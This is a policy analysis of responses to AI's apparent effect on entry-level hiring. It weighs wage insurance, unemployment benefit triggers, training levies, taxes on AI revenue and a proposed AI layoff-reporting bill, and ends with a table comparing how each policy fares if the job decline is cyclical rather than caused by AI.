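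*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra tax they paid and the lower spending on benefits covered the cost of the scheme. This is strong evidence for displaced workers around 50. However, the government stopped accepting new groups into Trade Adjustment Assistance in July 2022.

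A graduate who has never worked has no previous wage to insure. The government could use the typical pay for their degree instead, but would then also subsidise people who prefer a lower-paid job. Typical pay for a computing degree would be hard to set if AI is lowering it.

Unemployment insurance has the same gap. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats proposed wider eligibility and federal minimum standards for benefits (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Under their bill, people could claim for up to 52 weeks, instead of the usual 26, when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%.

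That trigger suits a deep recession better than a loss of entry-level jobs. Suppose AI removed the jobs of nine in every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 and none of them found other work. Workers in that age group make up less than a tenth of the workforce, so the national unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point. A trigger based on youth employment would respond sooner, though the extra weeks of benefits would still help only people who qualify for them.

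### Levies and taxes on AI

A training levy makes all large employers contribute to the cost of training, so firms that train workers are at less of a disadvantage to firms that poach them. In Britain, employers pay 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million and can get the money back only by spending it on approved training. But employers can choose whom to train, and they have often spent the money on older staff and master's-level courses. The government now restricts funding for master's-level courses mostly to people under 22.

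Brookings proposes a fund paid for by firms that automate entry-level jobs. Identifying those firms would be difficult. A bank that cuts its graduate intake from 100 to 50 would presumably pay, while a new rival that uses AI from the start and hires no graduates might pay nothing. The charge would also give firms a reason not to create junior jobs, since they might have to pay if they later cut them. A levy on every large employer, with refunds for training beginners, would avoid both problems.

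Some people in the AI industry support taxing AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that the government might take about 3% of the revenue from AI models and redistribute it. In October 2025 Anthropic also published policy ideas from outside economists, including taxes on AI use and public grants for training workers.

A 3% tax on AI revenue would raise money but would hardly change who gets hired. Suppose a firm spends $2,000 a year on AI that does work worth $45,000. Even if the AI company passed on the whole tax, the firm would pay only $60 more. Each $1 billion of AI revenue would bring in $30 million in tax, enough to train about 3,750 people at Per Scholas's cost of $8,000 each.

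A much higher tax on AI might save some junior jobs, but it would also make AI more expensive for nurses and novices who use it to work better. Companies could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers, unless the government taxed the hardware too.

AI companies have a commercial interest in this debate. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei repeated a forecast that half of entry-level jobs could disappear within five years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expected AI to affect junior jobs. The executives may be sincere, but they are also telling potential customers that their products can replace staff. A modest tax could also suit the companies if it prevented stricter rules, although they would lose some revenue.

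### Making firms report AI-related job changes

In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they left unfilled because of it.

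The count of unfilled posts would be especially useful, since the American decline has come mainly through less hiring. But a manager who stops recruiting may not know how much of the decision was due to AI. Companies can also exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, or play it down to avoid criticism. If a firm cancels ten planned vacancies after its sales fall and it adopts a chatbot, it could honestly attribute all ten cancellations to AI, or none.

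Figures such as how many beginners a firm hires and which AI systems it uses would be easier to check, because they do not require a judgement about the cause. Researchers could use them to compare firms. Warner has separately urged federal statistical agencies to collect more data on AI and work, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes another push by senators from both parties in July 2026.

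The Senate referred the reporting bill to a committee. The law firm Steptoe's selective list of AI bills, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), included only one enacted law as of August, on intimate images shared without consent.

### Which policies depend on the cause

Some of these policies make sense only if AI is reducing the demand for beginners, while others would help in any weak job market.

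| Policy | If the decline is mostly cyclical | If AI has permanently reduced junior work |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary hiring credit | Cheap, if employers do not expect it | Mainly delays the loss |
| Permanent tax cut for young workers | Expensive for a passing problem | Helps where beginners cost slightly too much |
| Apprenticeships and residency-style posts | Keep training going during a slump | More necessary, but costlier as beginners produce less |
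| Guaranteed six-month job | Fills the time until hiring recovers | Helps if it leads to an occupation that is still hiring |
| Workforce Pell grants | Students give up less pay to study | Help only if the new job is less exposed |
| Wage insurance | Helps displaced workers, not new entrants | The same |
| Levy on firms that automate | Taxes firms for a problem they did not cause | Raises money for training, but may discourage hiring |

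The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that young people need help to recover whether the cause is AI, remote work or the pandemic. Equitable Growth, a think tank focused on inequality, also argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty about AI is no reason to delay. Their case is strong for subsidised jobs, because a bad start to a career lowers earnings for years whatever caused it.

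The cause matters more for what happens after the subsidised job ends. In a slump, six months as an office assistant may be enough, because employers will soon want office assistants again. If AI is replacing them, those six months would be better spent in a hospital or on an electrician's apprenticeship. A government that does not know the cause could offer places in several industries, then pay for more in those where participants go on to find unsubsidised jobs.

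A levy on automation is harder to justify while the cause of the decline in entry-level jobs is uncertain. If interest rates or remote work explain most of the decline, the levy would make useful investment more expensive without bringing those jobs back. Governments could pay for the same places through general taxation or a training levy on all large employers, without having to decide which firms are to blame.
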